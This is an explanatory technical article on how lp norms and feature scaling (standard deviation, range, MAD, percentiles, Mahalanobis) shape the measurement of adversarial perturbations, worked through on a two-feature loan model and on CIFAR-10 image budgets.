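# Choosing an lp Norm and Scaling Features When Measuring Adversarial Perturbations

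## What an lp norm measures, and why units matter

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. The image-recognition network GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon. The altered picture, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), still looks like a panda to a person.

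*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) describes a bank customer who enters false information to get a loan application past a model that would otherwise reject it. The customer could inflate their salary, which a bank employee is likely to check, or misstate their number of pets, which probably nobody will check.

Both attacks depend on the change being small. For the photograph, the meaning of "small" is fairly clear, because every number is a brightness level. A loan form mixes dollars, years and yes-or-no answers, so it's much less clear what counts as a small change to all of them together.

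Let x be the original input, a list of n numbers with one for each feature, and let x′ be the altered input. The perturbation is the difference between them, δ = x′ − x. An lp norm, written ‖δ‖p, gives the size of the perturbation as a single number. The budget, ε, is the largest size that an attack may use, or that a defence should withstand. The norm ball is the set of all inputs within the budget, that is, every x + δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

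*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways an attacker can work with the budget ε. The attacker can fix ε and search inside the ball for the perturbation that does the most damage, which gives an error rate at that budget. Or the attacker can leave ε open and search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, which gives a distance.

### Four measures of size

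*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the lp norm of a perturbation as the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. Three values of p matter in practice, along with a simple count of the changed features.

- l1 adds up the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- l2 is straight-line length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
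- l∞ is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)
- l0 counts the changed features: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of features i with δᵢ ≠ 0

l0 is still called a norm, although strictly it isn't one, as *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out. Doubling every change must double a norm, but it doesn't affect l0, which only counts how many features changed.

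| Perturbation | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 4) | 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | √4 = 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows show that which perturbation is larger depends on p. Changing four features by 1 and changing one feature by 2 are the same size under l2. Under l1, the single change is half as large as the four small ones combined, and under l∞ it is twice as large.

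With two features, the l1 ball is a diamond whose corners lie along the axes at distance ε from the original input. The l2 ball is a disc of radius ε, and the l∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε parallel to the axes. For the same ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square, so a budget of 1 allows more perturbations under l∞ than under l1. The l0 "ball" with a budget of one feature is a cross made of two infinite lines through the original input, because l0 limits how many features change but not how far they move. An l0 attack therefore needs some other limit, such as the range of values that a feature can take.

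The shapes also affect which perturbations an attack produces. Minimising l1 tends to give a perturbation at a corner of the diamond, where most features are unchanged. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) notes in a study of fraud detection that minimising l∞ favours small changes to many features. Minimising l2 reduces the overall distance, but can still change a few features by a large amount.

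### How attacks and training use the budget

The gradient-sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues needs one step. A model's loss, L, is a number that grows as its output gets further from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the slope for each feature: how fast the loss rises as that feature rises. The attack throws away the steepness, keeps only the sign, and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

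x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the model's parameters. Every feature with a nonzero slope moves by exactly ε, so the result sits at a corner of the l∞ square (or box, with more features). The attack works because small changes add up. In a linear model with n features whose weights have average magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with n while the l∞ size stays at ε.

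Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps of size α. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where t numbers the steps and Π, the projection, pulls any point that has left the norm ball back to the nearest point inside it. For l∞ this just means cutting each feature's total change back to ε. The attack usually starts from a random point in the ball, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

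*The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, by Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, lists the step used for each norm. If the gradient is (3, −4), the l∞ step goes in the direction (1, −1). The l2 step divides the gradient by its length and goes in the direction (0.6, −0.8). The l0 step changes only the feature with the steepest slope, so its direction is (0, −1).

Adversarial training uses these attacks to build a defence. At each round the attack finds a perturbation inside the ball that raises the loss as far as it can, and training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues express this as a minimum over a maximum:

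min over θ of the average, over the data, of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training to cut a network's error rate on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But this training pushes the model to give the same answer across every change in the ball the trainer chose, including any that should alter the answer, and it doesn't specifically address changes outside that ball.

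### What the size is supposed to stand for

A norm can be used to keep a change unnoticed, to keep the true label unchanged, or to represent the attacker's effort. Papers often switch between these purposes, but the right budget depends on which one is intended.

In the panda example, the perturbation is meant to go unnoticed. Even for images, though, lp norms match human perception only loosely. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one under any lp norm. They also looked for a real system in which an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and couldn't find a compelling one. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match, for instance, has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate odd cropping.

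Keeping the true label unchanged is a looser requirement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual assumption that a small enough change does not alter what the input is, so the model's answer shouldn't change either. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses budgets that researchers had chosen on this basis. The panda paper illustrates both purposes. For the digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (ink), more than thirty times the panda's 0.007. Anyone can see a change that large, but they defended it by pointing out that people still read the digits without difficulty.

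An lp norm also doesn't measure the attacker's effort. Gilmer and colleagues compare putting carefully computed stickers on a stop sign with knocking the sign over. Knocking it over changes the pixels enormously but takes no expertise. For tabular data, *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that closeness in an lp norm may have nothing to do with what limits the attacker, and that some successful attacks are worth far more to the attacker than others.

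For the loan applicant, the three purposes lead to different perturbation budgets. Suppose the applicant claims to earn $90,000 but really earns $30,000. The lie doesn't change the applicant's ability to repay, so the true label stays the same however big the lie is, and preserving the label puts no upper limit on the budget. Going unnoticed does limit the budget if the bank checks incomes. Effort sets another limit, which depends on how hard it is to forge a convincing payslip. But if the applicant actually got a $60,000 raise, the true label might well change, and a model that ignored the raise would be making a mistake.

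### Adding dollars to years

If a model uses income in dollars and age in years, adding $1,000 to income has size 1,000 under l1, l2 and l∞, while adding 10 years to age has size 10. The income change is therefore a hundred times larger. If income is recorded in thousands of dollars instead, the sizes become 1 and 10, so the age change is larger, even though the changes themselves are the same. With income in dollars, a perturbation that makes both changes has an l2 size of √(1,000² + 10²), which adds squared dollars to squared years. That sum has no meaning until each change is divided by a scale in its own unit.

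Attacks also depend on the units. A gradient-sign step with ε = 1 changes age by one year and income by either one dollar or a thousand dollars, depending on the unit used for income. Switching income from dollars to thousands of dollars also multiplies its slope by 1,000, which can change which feature an l0 step alters.

The l0 count doesn't depend on units. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, prefer it partly for that reason, since differing scales compromise the other three measures. But l0 ignores the size of a change, so a raise of one dollar and a raise of a million dollars each count as one change.

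*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) shows how much scaling matters on real records. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise, and finding one is the same search as finding a small adversarial perturbation. The model in question predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their entrance exam score (LSAT) and their race. The search looked for the nearest record with an average predicted grade, under three distances. These are the results for three of the students, whose recorded race stayed the same throughout:

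| Original GPA / LSAT | Squared l2, no scaling | Squared l2, scaled by standard deviation | l1, scaled by median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 / 39.0 | 1.5 / 38.4 | 3.0 / 34.0 | 3.1 / 34.0 |
| 3.7 / 48.0 | −1.6 / 45.9 | 3.5 / 33.1 | 3.7 / 32.4 |
| 2.7 / 18.3 | 8.4 / 20.6 | 2.9 / 34.1 | 2.7 / 34.9 |

Without scaling, a point of GPA costs as much as a point on the exam, although GPA covers a far narrower range. So the search moves GPA, and arrives at averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With scaling the GPAs are believable again, and with l1 on top they don't change at all. (The scaled l2 formula in the paper divides each squared change by the standard deviation and not by its square, which strictly leaves one factor of the unit behind.)

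### The usual scales

Normalisation means dividing each feature's change δᵢ by a scale sᵢ before taking the norm. It is a special case of a weighted norm, which multiplies each change by a chosen weight, here 1/sᵢ. In the two-feature picture, normalisation turns the l2 disc into an ellipse and the l∞ square into a rectangle. Three scales are common, each based on different information from the data.

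Range scaling uses the largest value minus the smallest, so it depends on two records and ignores the rest. Standardisation uses the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Every record counts, and remote ones count heavily because of the squaring. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the middle value of the distances from the median:

MAD = median of |Xⱼ − median(X)| over all records j

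Five made-up incomes show the difference. Four of them are $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and the fifth is either $60,000 or $260,000.

| Scale | Top income $60,000 | A $20,000 change counts as | Top income $260,000 | A $20,000 change counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $40,000 | 0.50 | $240,000 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | about $14,100 | 1.41 | about $90,600 | 0.22 |
| MAD | $10,000 | 2.00 | $10,000 | 2.00 |

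One rich applicant makes the same raise look about six times smaller under the first two scales and has no effect on the third. This robustness to outliers is one reason *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends MAD as a first choice. But when more than half the records share one value, as often happens with yes-or-no features, the MAD is zero and the division fails.

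All three scales treat features one at a time. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how features move together. With V as the covariance matrix, which holds each feature's variance and how each pair varies jointly, the formula is

√(δᵀ V⁻¹ δ)

If two standardised features, such as income and rent, have a correlation of 0.8, raising both by one standard deviation has a Mahalanobis size of 1.05. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has a size of 3.16, because few people have a high income and a low rent. Plain l2 gives 1.41 for both changes. However, estimating V requires a covariance for every pair of features, and V⁻¹ doesn't exist if one feature is an exact linear function of others.

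Categorical features cause problems under any of these. One-hot encoding represents a category as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen category, so a change of marital status might turn (0, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 0). Every such change has an l2 size of √2, or about 1.41. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that a budget small enough to keep numerical changes modest rules out category changes, while one large enough to allow category changes also allows huge numerical changes. If income runs from 0 to 1 after range scaling, changing marital status is a larger perturbation than moving income from the lowest value in the dataset to the highest.

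A more basic limit is that these scales only describe how much people in a dataset differ from one another. We can't tell from the data alone whether one person could change a feature, or whether anybody would notice. For example, ages vary a lot across loan applicants, so any of the three scales makes a change of a few years look small, even though no applicant can get younger.

### Features that an attacker cannot change

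Mathov and colleagues call such features immutable, giving a patient's blood type and a customer's history of financial transactions as examples. An attacker can change the recorded value but not the fact it records. Requiring δᵢ = 0 for every immutable feature i keeps the perturbation from changing these features. Their attack must also keep the whole record plausible, so even a small perturbation is ruled out if it puts the year of death before the year of birth.

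Feature space consists of the numbers a model receives, and problem space consists of the real objects those numbers describe, such as programs, web pages, or loan applications. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) defines a feature mapping that turns each object into its list of numbers. For software, this mapping usually has no inverse, so an attacker may know exactly which δ would fool the model and still have no program that produces it. The changed program must also keep its original function, look plausible to an analyst, and survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code. Pasting in one piece of working code can alter many features at once, so a large δ may take only a single easy edit even when a tiny one is impossible.

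This weakens a common argument for lp budgets. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against lp attacks will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, though they accept that surviving lp attacks doesn't prove a model safe against realistic ones. The argument is reasonable for images when the attacker can set the pixels directly. It is much less convincing for a loan model whose answer flips only when the applicant's credit history changes, if the bank gets that history from a source the applicant can't alter.

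## A loan model with two features, worked by hand

Suppose a bank scores loan applications on income and age. The score adds 0.00004 for every dollar of income and 0.05 for every year of age, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 3.5. An applicant who is 30 and earns $40,000 gets 1.6 for income and 1.5 for age, for a total of 3.1, which is 0.4 short of approval.

Adding eight years of age would close the gap, since 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. Adding $10,000 of income would also close it, as would any mixture that replaces some of the eight years with $1,250 each, such as four years and $5,000. These changes all have the same effect on the model's score, but which one counts as the smallest perturbation depends on the norm and on how we scale each feature.

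### The smallest change that flips a linear model

Let w be the list of weights and g the gap. The attacker needs a perturbation that satisfies

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ = g

and has the smallest possible ‖δ‖p. An appendix to *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) solves this in a few lines. The effect of any perturbation on the score equals its size times the score it gains per unit of size. To close a fixed gap with the least size, the attacker should therefore move in the direction with the highest gain per unit. Mathematicians call that highest gain the dual norm of the weights. By a standard result, Hölder's inequality, it is itself an lp norm, with a different exponent q:

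smallest ‖δ‖p = g / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

We can check the three common cases without the inequality. Under l1, a unit of change in any feature adds the same amount to the perturbation's norm, so the attacker does best by changing only the feature whose weight is largest in absolute value. The gain per unit is then that absolute value, which is the l∞ norm of w.

The l∞ size of a perturbation is its largest change to any one feature, so once one feature has moved by some amount, moving the others by the same amount adds nothing to the size. The attacker therefore moves every feature equally, and the gain per unit of size is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the l1 norm of w.

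With l2, a small change in a second feature adds little to the perturbation's length. If one feature has already moved by 10, moving another by 1 raises the length only from 10 to √101, or about 10.05. The most effective perturbation therefore changes both features in proportion to their weights, and the dual of l2 is l2 itself.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove the same formula with a picture. They grow the norm ball around the input until it touches the boundary where the model's answer changes. Under l1 and l∞, the ball touches the boundary at a corner.

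The general formula for the perturbation itself is

δᵢ = g · sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(q−1) / (‖w‖q)^q

The mathematics is older than research on adversarial examples in neural networks. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) placed a plane between two sets of points using an explicit formula for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits its version, which covers every p ≥ 1, to another 1997 work, by Melachrinoudis.

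The formula also helps with neural networks, which aren't linear. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces the network near the current input with its best linear approximation, using the gradient as w. It then applies the formula, moves the input, and repeats until the network's answer changes. The perturbations it finds are small, but not guaranteed to be the smallest. On GoogLeNet, their l2 length averaged 0.0019 times that of the image, compared with 0.047 times for the gradient-sign attack.

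Part of that gap comes from how they compared the attacks. The gradient-sign step changes every pixel by the same amount, which is the best attack on a linear model under l∞, but they measured it in l2. They also used a single perturbation size for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, so many images received a bigger perturbation than necessary.

### The same applicant under four scalings

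To scale a feature by s, we divide its change by s and multiply its weight by s, which leaves the score unchanged. With income in thousands of dollars, for example, the weight becomes 0.04 per unit. The table gives the smallest attack on the loan model under each norm, converted back into dollars and years. The last scaling, by range, appears twice, with different top incomes and a lowest income of zero. The standard deviations and ranges are made up.

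| One unit of income / age | Scaled weights | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 / 1 year | 0.00004 / 0.05 | 8 years | 8.0 years and less than a cent | 8.0 years and $7.99 |
| $1,000 / 1 year | 0.04 / 0.05 | 8 years | $3,902 and 4.9 years | $4,444 and 4.4 years |
| Standard deviation: $30,000 / 12 years | 1.2 / 0.6 | $10,000 | $8,000 and 1.6 years | $6,667 and 2.7 years |
| Range: $200,000 / 60 years | 8 / 3 | $10,000 | $8,767 and 1.0 year | $7,273 and 2.2 years |
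| Range: $500,000 / 60 years | 20 / 3 | $10,000 | $9,780 and 0.2 years | $8,696 and 1.0 year |

With the l2 norm and features measured in standard deviations, the squared weights add up to 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8. Income rises by 0.4 × 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.267 standard deviations, which is $8,000, and age rises by 0.4 × 0.6 / 1.8 = 0.133, which is 1.6 years. The extra income adds 0.32 to the score and the extra age adds 0.08, which together close the gap of 0.4.

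When money is measured in raw dollars, the choice of norm hardly matters. A one-dollar change counts as much towards the size of the perturbation as a one-year change, but it moves the score only 1/1,250 as much. Under every norm, the perturbation is therefore about eight years of age and almost no money. Anyone who compared l1, l2 and l∞ only on this version of the data would conclude that p makes no difference.

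The rest of the table follows from comparing two exchange rates. In the model, a year of age is worth $1,250 of income. Each scaling also sets a rate, the number of dollars that count the same as a year: $1,000 in the second row and $30,000 / 12 = $2,500 in the third. Under l1, the smallest attack changes only age if the scaling's rate is below $1,250 and only income if it is above. Even a trivial choice of units can therefore change the l1 answer. If the bank recorded income in thousands of pounds, at $1.30 to the pound, the rate would be $1,300 and the smallest l1 attack would change from 8 years to $10,000.

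The l∞ attack always changes income and age in the ratio set by the scaling, so switching from thousands of dollars to standard deviations raises that ratio from $1,000 to $2,500 per year of age. The l2 attack's ratio is the square of the scaling's ratio divided by 1,250, so the same switch raises it from $800 to $5,000 per year. In general, the split between the features depends more on the scaling when p is lower. Someone who picks l1 because it changes few features should therefore choose the units with particular care, since they determine which feature the attack changes.

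Researchers use several of these combinations. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) divides each numerical change by the feature's standard deviation and adds up the results, which is l1 with the third row's scaling. *CaFA* (2025), an attack on neural networks that classify tabular data, divides each change by the feature's range and limits the largest result, which is l∞ with range scaling. For credit scorecards, *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) suggests dividing by either the median absolute deviation or the range. The smallest attack on the loan model changes income by $10,000 under the first paper's measure. Under *CaFA*'s measure, it changes income by $7,273 and the other feature by 2.2 years if the top income is $200,000.

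### What one rich applicant does to the range

A single record in the dataset could account for the difference between the last two rows of the table. Suppose the highest earner makes $500,000 instead of $200,000. A $10,000 change in income then shrinks from 0.05 of the range to 0.02. The smallest l∞ attack now changes income by $1,423 more than before and age by less than half as much, and its size falls from 0.036 to 0.017. If the bank wanted its model to withstand every perturbation up to 0.03, the decision on our 30-year-old would meet this requirement with the first dataset and fail it with the second, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

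Real datasets contain outliers like this. Scikit-learn's *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers* reports very large ones in the California housing data, in both the median income of a block and the average number of people per house.

Standardisation reduces the problem. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a mean income of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000. Raising the top income from $200,000 to $500,000 increases the standard deviation by about a tenth, to about $32,900, but multiplies the range by 2.5.

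Percentiles avoid the problem here, because making the richest person richer doesn't change anyone's rank. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) sets its limits in percentiles, so a budget of 0.05 lets a feature move up or down by five percentiles. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) use percentiles to measure how hard it would be for a rejected applicant to get a different decision, and they point out that this measure stays the same when the units change.

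But percentiles make the size of a raise depend on how many people earn similar amounts. A $10,000 raise moves an applicant past many people in the middle of the income distribution but very few near the top, so it looks smaller for a rich applicant. That seems wrong if the change is a lie on a form, which takes about the same effort at any income. Ustun and colleagues have a second cost function that counteracts this effect by giving more weight to percentile changes near the top, where they consider each further percentile harder to gain. It assigns a move from the 90th to the 95th percentile more than six times the value of a move from the 50th to the 55th.

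### Counting the changed features

The smallest l0 attack on the loan model has size 1 in every row of the table, because changing either feature alone is enough to change the decision. But l0 counts only how many features change, not by how much, so a change of $10,000, a change of eight years and a change of $10 million all have the same size.

Capping the size of each change fixes this, but it makes the count depend on the features' units again. *CaFA* limits the range-scaled change in each ordered feature while also trying to change as few features as possible. Suppose the cap is 0.04 of the range and the top income is $200,000. Income can then rise by at most $8,000 and age by at most 2.4 years. Neither change is enough alone, but together they add 0.44 to the score, so the smallest l0 attack has size 2. If the top income is $500,000, the same cap lets income rise by $20,000, and changing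 income alone is enough again.

### Rescaling a feature is the same as weighting the norm

The table treats each scaling as a change to the data, but we could leave the data in dollars and years and change the norm instead. If we divide both the original and the altered income by 30,000, the difference between them is also divided by 30,000. An ordinary l2 norm on the rescaled data is therefore

√((δ_income / 30,000)² + (δ_age / 12)²)

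which is a weighted l2 norm on the original data, with weights 1/30,000 and 1/12. Standardisation usually also subtracts the mean, and range scaling subtracts the lowest value, but these steps cancel out because they shift x and x′ equally.

In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues write the budget as ‖Ωδ‖p ≤ ε, where Ω is a square matrix. If Ω is diagonal, this is a weighted norm, and a change to feature i alone can be as large as ε/Ωᵢᵢ. The paper's supplementary material (2021) derives the dual norm for this budget in a proof about neural networks. For the loan model, computing the dual norm means dividing each model weight by Ωᵢᵢ and then taking the q-norm. When Ωᵢᵢ = 1/sᵢ, the division gives the scaled weights in the table.

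So p and the weights are separate choices. The weights determine how much change in one feature counts the same as a given change in another, and p determines how the weighted changes combine. A budget of "l2, ε = 0.3" doesn't define an attack on tabular data until we know the weights, which might come from standard deviations, each feature's importance to the model, or the monetary cost of a change.

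This equivalence holds for an already trained model. If the bank rescales its data and retrains, the new model may differ, because many training methods penalise large weights. A weight of 0.00004 per dollar is barely penalised, but the same weight expressed as 1.2 per standard deviation is penalised much more.

Off-diagonal entries of Ω let the norm account for correlations between features, as the Mahalanobis distance does. Rescaling each feature separately can't do this. Suppose income and age have a correlation of 0.5, because older applicants tend to earn more. The smallest attack under the Mahalanobis distance raises income by $7,143 and age by 2.3 years, compared with $8,000 and 1.6 years under l2 with each feature divided by its standard deviation. The attack shifts toward age because raising both features together counts as a smaller change under the Mahalanobis distance.

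### Nobody can change their age

Most of the attacks in the table require the applicant to be older than they are. If the bank takes the date of birth from an identity document, the applicant can't change the age it uses. In the method of Ustun and colleagues, someone has to list, before the search begins, the changes that each person could make. Age is immutable, and some features can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a PhD but can't lose one.

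Setting the change in age to zero leaves one equation, 0.00004 × δ_income = 0.4, so δ_income is $10,000. This perturbation has a single nonzero entry, so its size is the same under l1, l2 and l∞. Scaling doesn't change the attack, only its measured size, which is 10,000 in raw dollars and 0.33 in standard deviations.

A test that allows changes to age makes this model look weaker than it is. With features measured in standard deviations under the l∞ norm, the test finds an attack of size 0.22, but the applicant needs one of size 0.33. In raw dollars, it finds an attack of size 8, but the only one the applicant can carry out has size 10,000.

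The choice of norm matters again when several features can change. Ustun and colleagues trained linear models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers and assumed that people could change only their education and their spending and payment patterns. One person rejected by the most accurate model could get credit by raising their latest payment from $0 to $790. A payment of $515 would be enough if the number of months with a zero balance in the last six also rose from one to two. With four such months, they would need no payment. The second zero-balance month is therefore worth $275 of payment in this model, just as a year of age is worth $1,250 in ours. Someone still has to decide how many dollars of payment take the same effort as one of those months.

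Other customers in that study could not change the decision. Ustun and colleagues traced this to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. The same could happen in our example if the bank ignored income above $45,000. The applicant could then gain at most 0.2 from income, and no budget would be large enough for a successful attack.

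## Images: one shared unit, and the choice of p still matters

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue channel. That makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features, each a brightness level from 0 to 255.

One level of red counts the same as one level of blue, so there is no need to weigh dollars against years, as there was in the loan model. Most papers divide every brightness by 255 so that it runs from 0 to 1. This shrinks all changes by the same factor, so the smallest attack under each norm stays the same. The norm's purpose is also clearer for images. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes lp norms as a substitute for human perception in images, and as a more arbitrary limit on the attacker elsewhere. Researchers still have to choose p and the budget,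 and both choices greatly affect the results.

### Where 8/255 and 0.5 came from

The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 under l∞, which lets every channel of every pixel change by up to eight levels, and 0.5 under l2. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adopts both as the commonly used values, writing 0.5 as 128/255, but doesn't explain where they come from.

Goodfellow and colleagues made the early argument for l∞, reasoning that a digital camera can't register a change smaller than one brightness level, so a model shouldn't react to one either. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since people also respond to how many pixels change. The argument also supports a budget of only about one level, as in the panda picture, not eight.

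Researchers often use pixel p-norms out of habit. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27, each with more than 100 citations, that used pixel p-norms in attacks. Half of the 27 used them because other papers did, one-fifth assumed without evidence that they match human perception, and the remainder gave no justification.

Budgets can also change when one paper cites another. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) uses budgets of 12 under l1, 0.5 under l2 and 8/255 under l∞, and cites *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019). But Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 budgets were 2000/255 (about 7.8) under l1 and 4/255 under l∞, and they didn't train against l2 on that dataset.

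The best justification for 8/255 is probably the one behind RobustBench, that a person can still tell what the picture shows. That claim needs to be tested with human participants.

### Converting one budget into another

If an attack changes all n features by the same amount ε, its l∞ size is ε, its l2 size is ε√n and its l1 size is εn. For a CIFAR-10 image, √3,072 is about 55.4, so an l∞ change of 8/255 can reach an l2 length of 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74. That is about three and a half times the customary l2 budget. (A channel already at 0 or 255 can move in only one direction, but it can still move by eight levels, so every image has perturbations of this length.)

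The table compares three common budgets. The second and third columns are in brightness levels out of 255, and the last two use the scale from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Most that one channel can change | Change if spread evenly over all channels | Largest l1 size | Largest l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 96.4 | 1.74 |
| l2, 0.5 | 127.5 | 2.3 | 27.7 | 0.5 |
| l1, 12 | 255 | 1.0 | 12 | 3.46 |

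None of these balls contains another. The l2 budget allows one channel to change by sixteen times the l∞ budget. But an attack that moves channels by the full eight levels can change only 254 of the 3,072 before it exceeds an l2 length of 0.5.

A score at 0.5 under l2 and a score at 8/255 under l∞ therefore come from tests of different difficulty. Jin and colleagues trained the same type of network against each. The l∞ version correctly classified 82.4% of unaltered test images and 52.8% after an attack, while the l2 version classified 88.8% and 68.8%. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, likewise found the smallest loss for CIFAR-10 models built for l2 at 0.5. Spread evenly, the l2 budget allows only 2.3 levels of change per channel, compared with 8 under l∞, so these results don't show that l2 robustness is easier in general.

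Budgets don't carry over between image sizes either. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 features, and an l2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each one by a third of a brightness level. An l∞ budget of 4/255 on the same photograph, half the CIFAR-10 figure, allows a perturbation with an l2 length of up to 6.1.

### What the attacks look like

An l0 attack alters a few pixels, or even just one. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) note in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* that such attacks are hard to compute with the usual methods because the attacker must search combinations of pixels. They describe l1 attacks as very effective against robust models but easy to spot on small images, where odd-coloured pixels appear scattered across the picture. In large photographs, these changes are much less visible. An l2 attack is usually invisible to a person, but Tran and colleagues judge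 that it reduces the model's accuracy too little. They attribute the popularity of l∞ attacks, which spread faint noise over the whole picture, to the drawbacks of the others.

An l1 budget allows large changes to a few pixels, but an attack may not need them. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a second limit, c, to each channel:

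‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c

For CIFAR-10 they set B to 4, so an unrestricted attack could turn four channels from black to full brightness. With c at 16/255, it has to change at least 64 channels to use all of B. One attack fooled a standard network on 96.0% of images without the cap and 92.7% with it. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success, while the largest change to any channel fell by a median of 80%. Isolated bright pixels are therefore mostly a by-product of how l1 attacks search. The cap has to be in place during the search, though. Trimming a finished perturbation down to the cap lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points, because the attack couldn't move the trimmed amount to other channels.

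### Values of p between 1 and 2

The norm's definition also allows values of p other than 1, 2 and infinity. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) tested values of p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on nine image networks and four datasets. They wanted perturbations that are sparse, with most of the change in few pixels, and smooth, with neighbouring pixels changing by similar amounts. Earlier work had linked both properties to attacks that people find hard to see.

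For every network, dataset and p, they chose the ε that cut the network's accuracy to a third of its normal value, so that the perturbations they compared were about equally effective. Using the same ε throughout would have been unfair, because it allows different amounts of damage at different p.

One of their two sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, uses the ratio of two norms:

(√n − ‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂) / (√n − 1)

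The sparsity measure is 0 if every feature changes by the same amount and 1 if only one feature changes. Unlike l0, it is barely affected by tiny changes in many pixels. The study used three measures of smoothness. Two of them blur or filter the perturbation and record how much it changes, since a smooth pattern changes little.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise between smoothness and sparsity was at a p between 1.3 and 1.5. The best values clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks. For transformers they varied more, but were mostly between 1.4 and 1.5.

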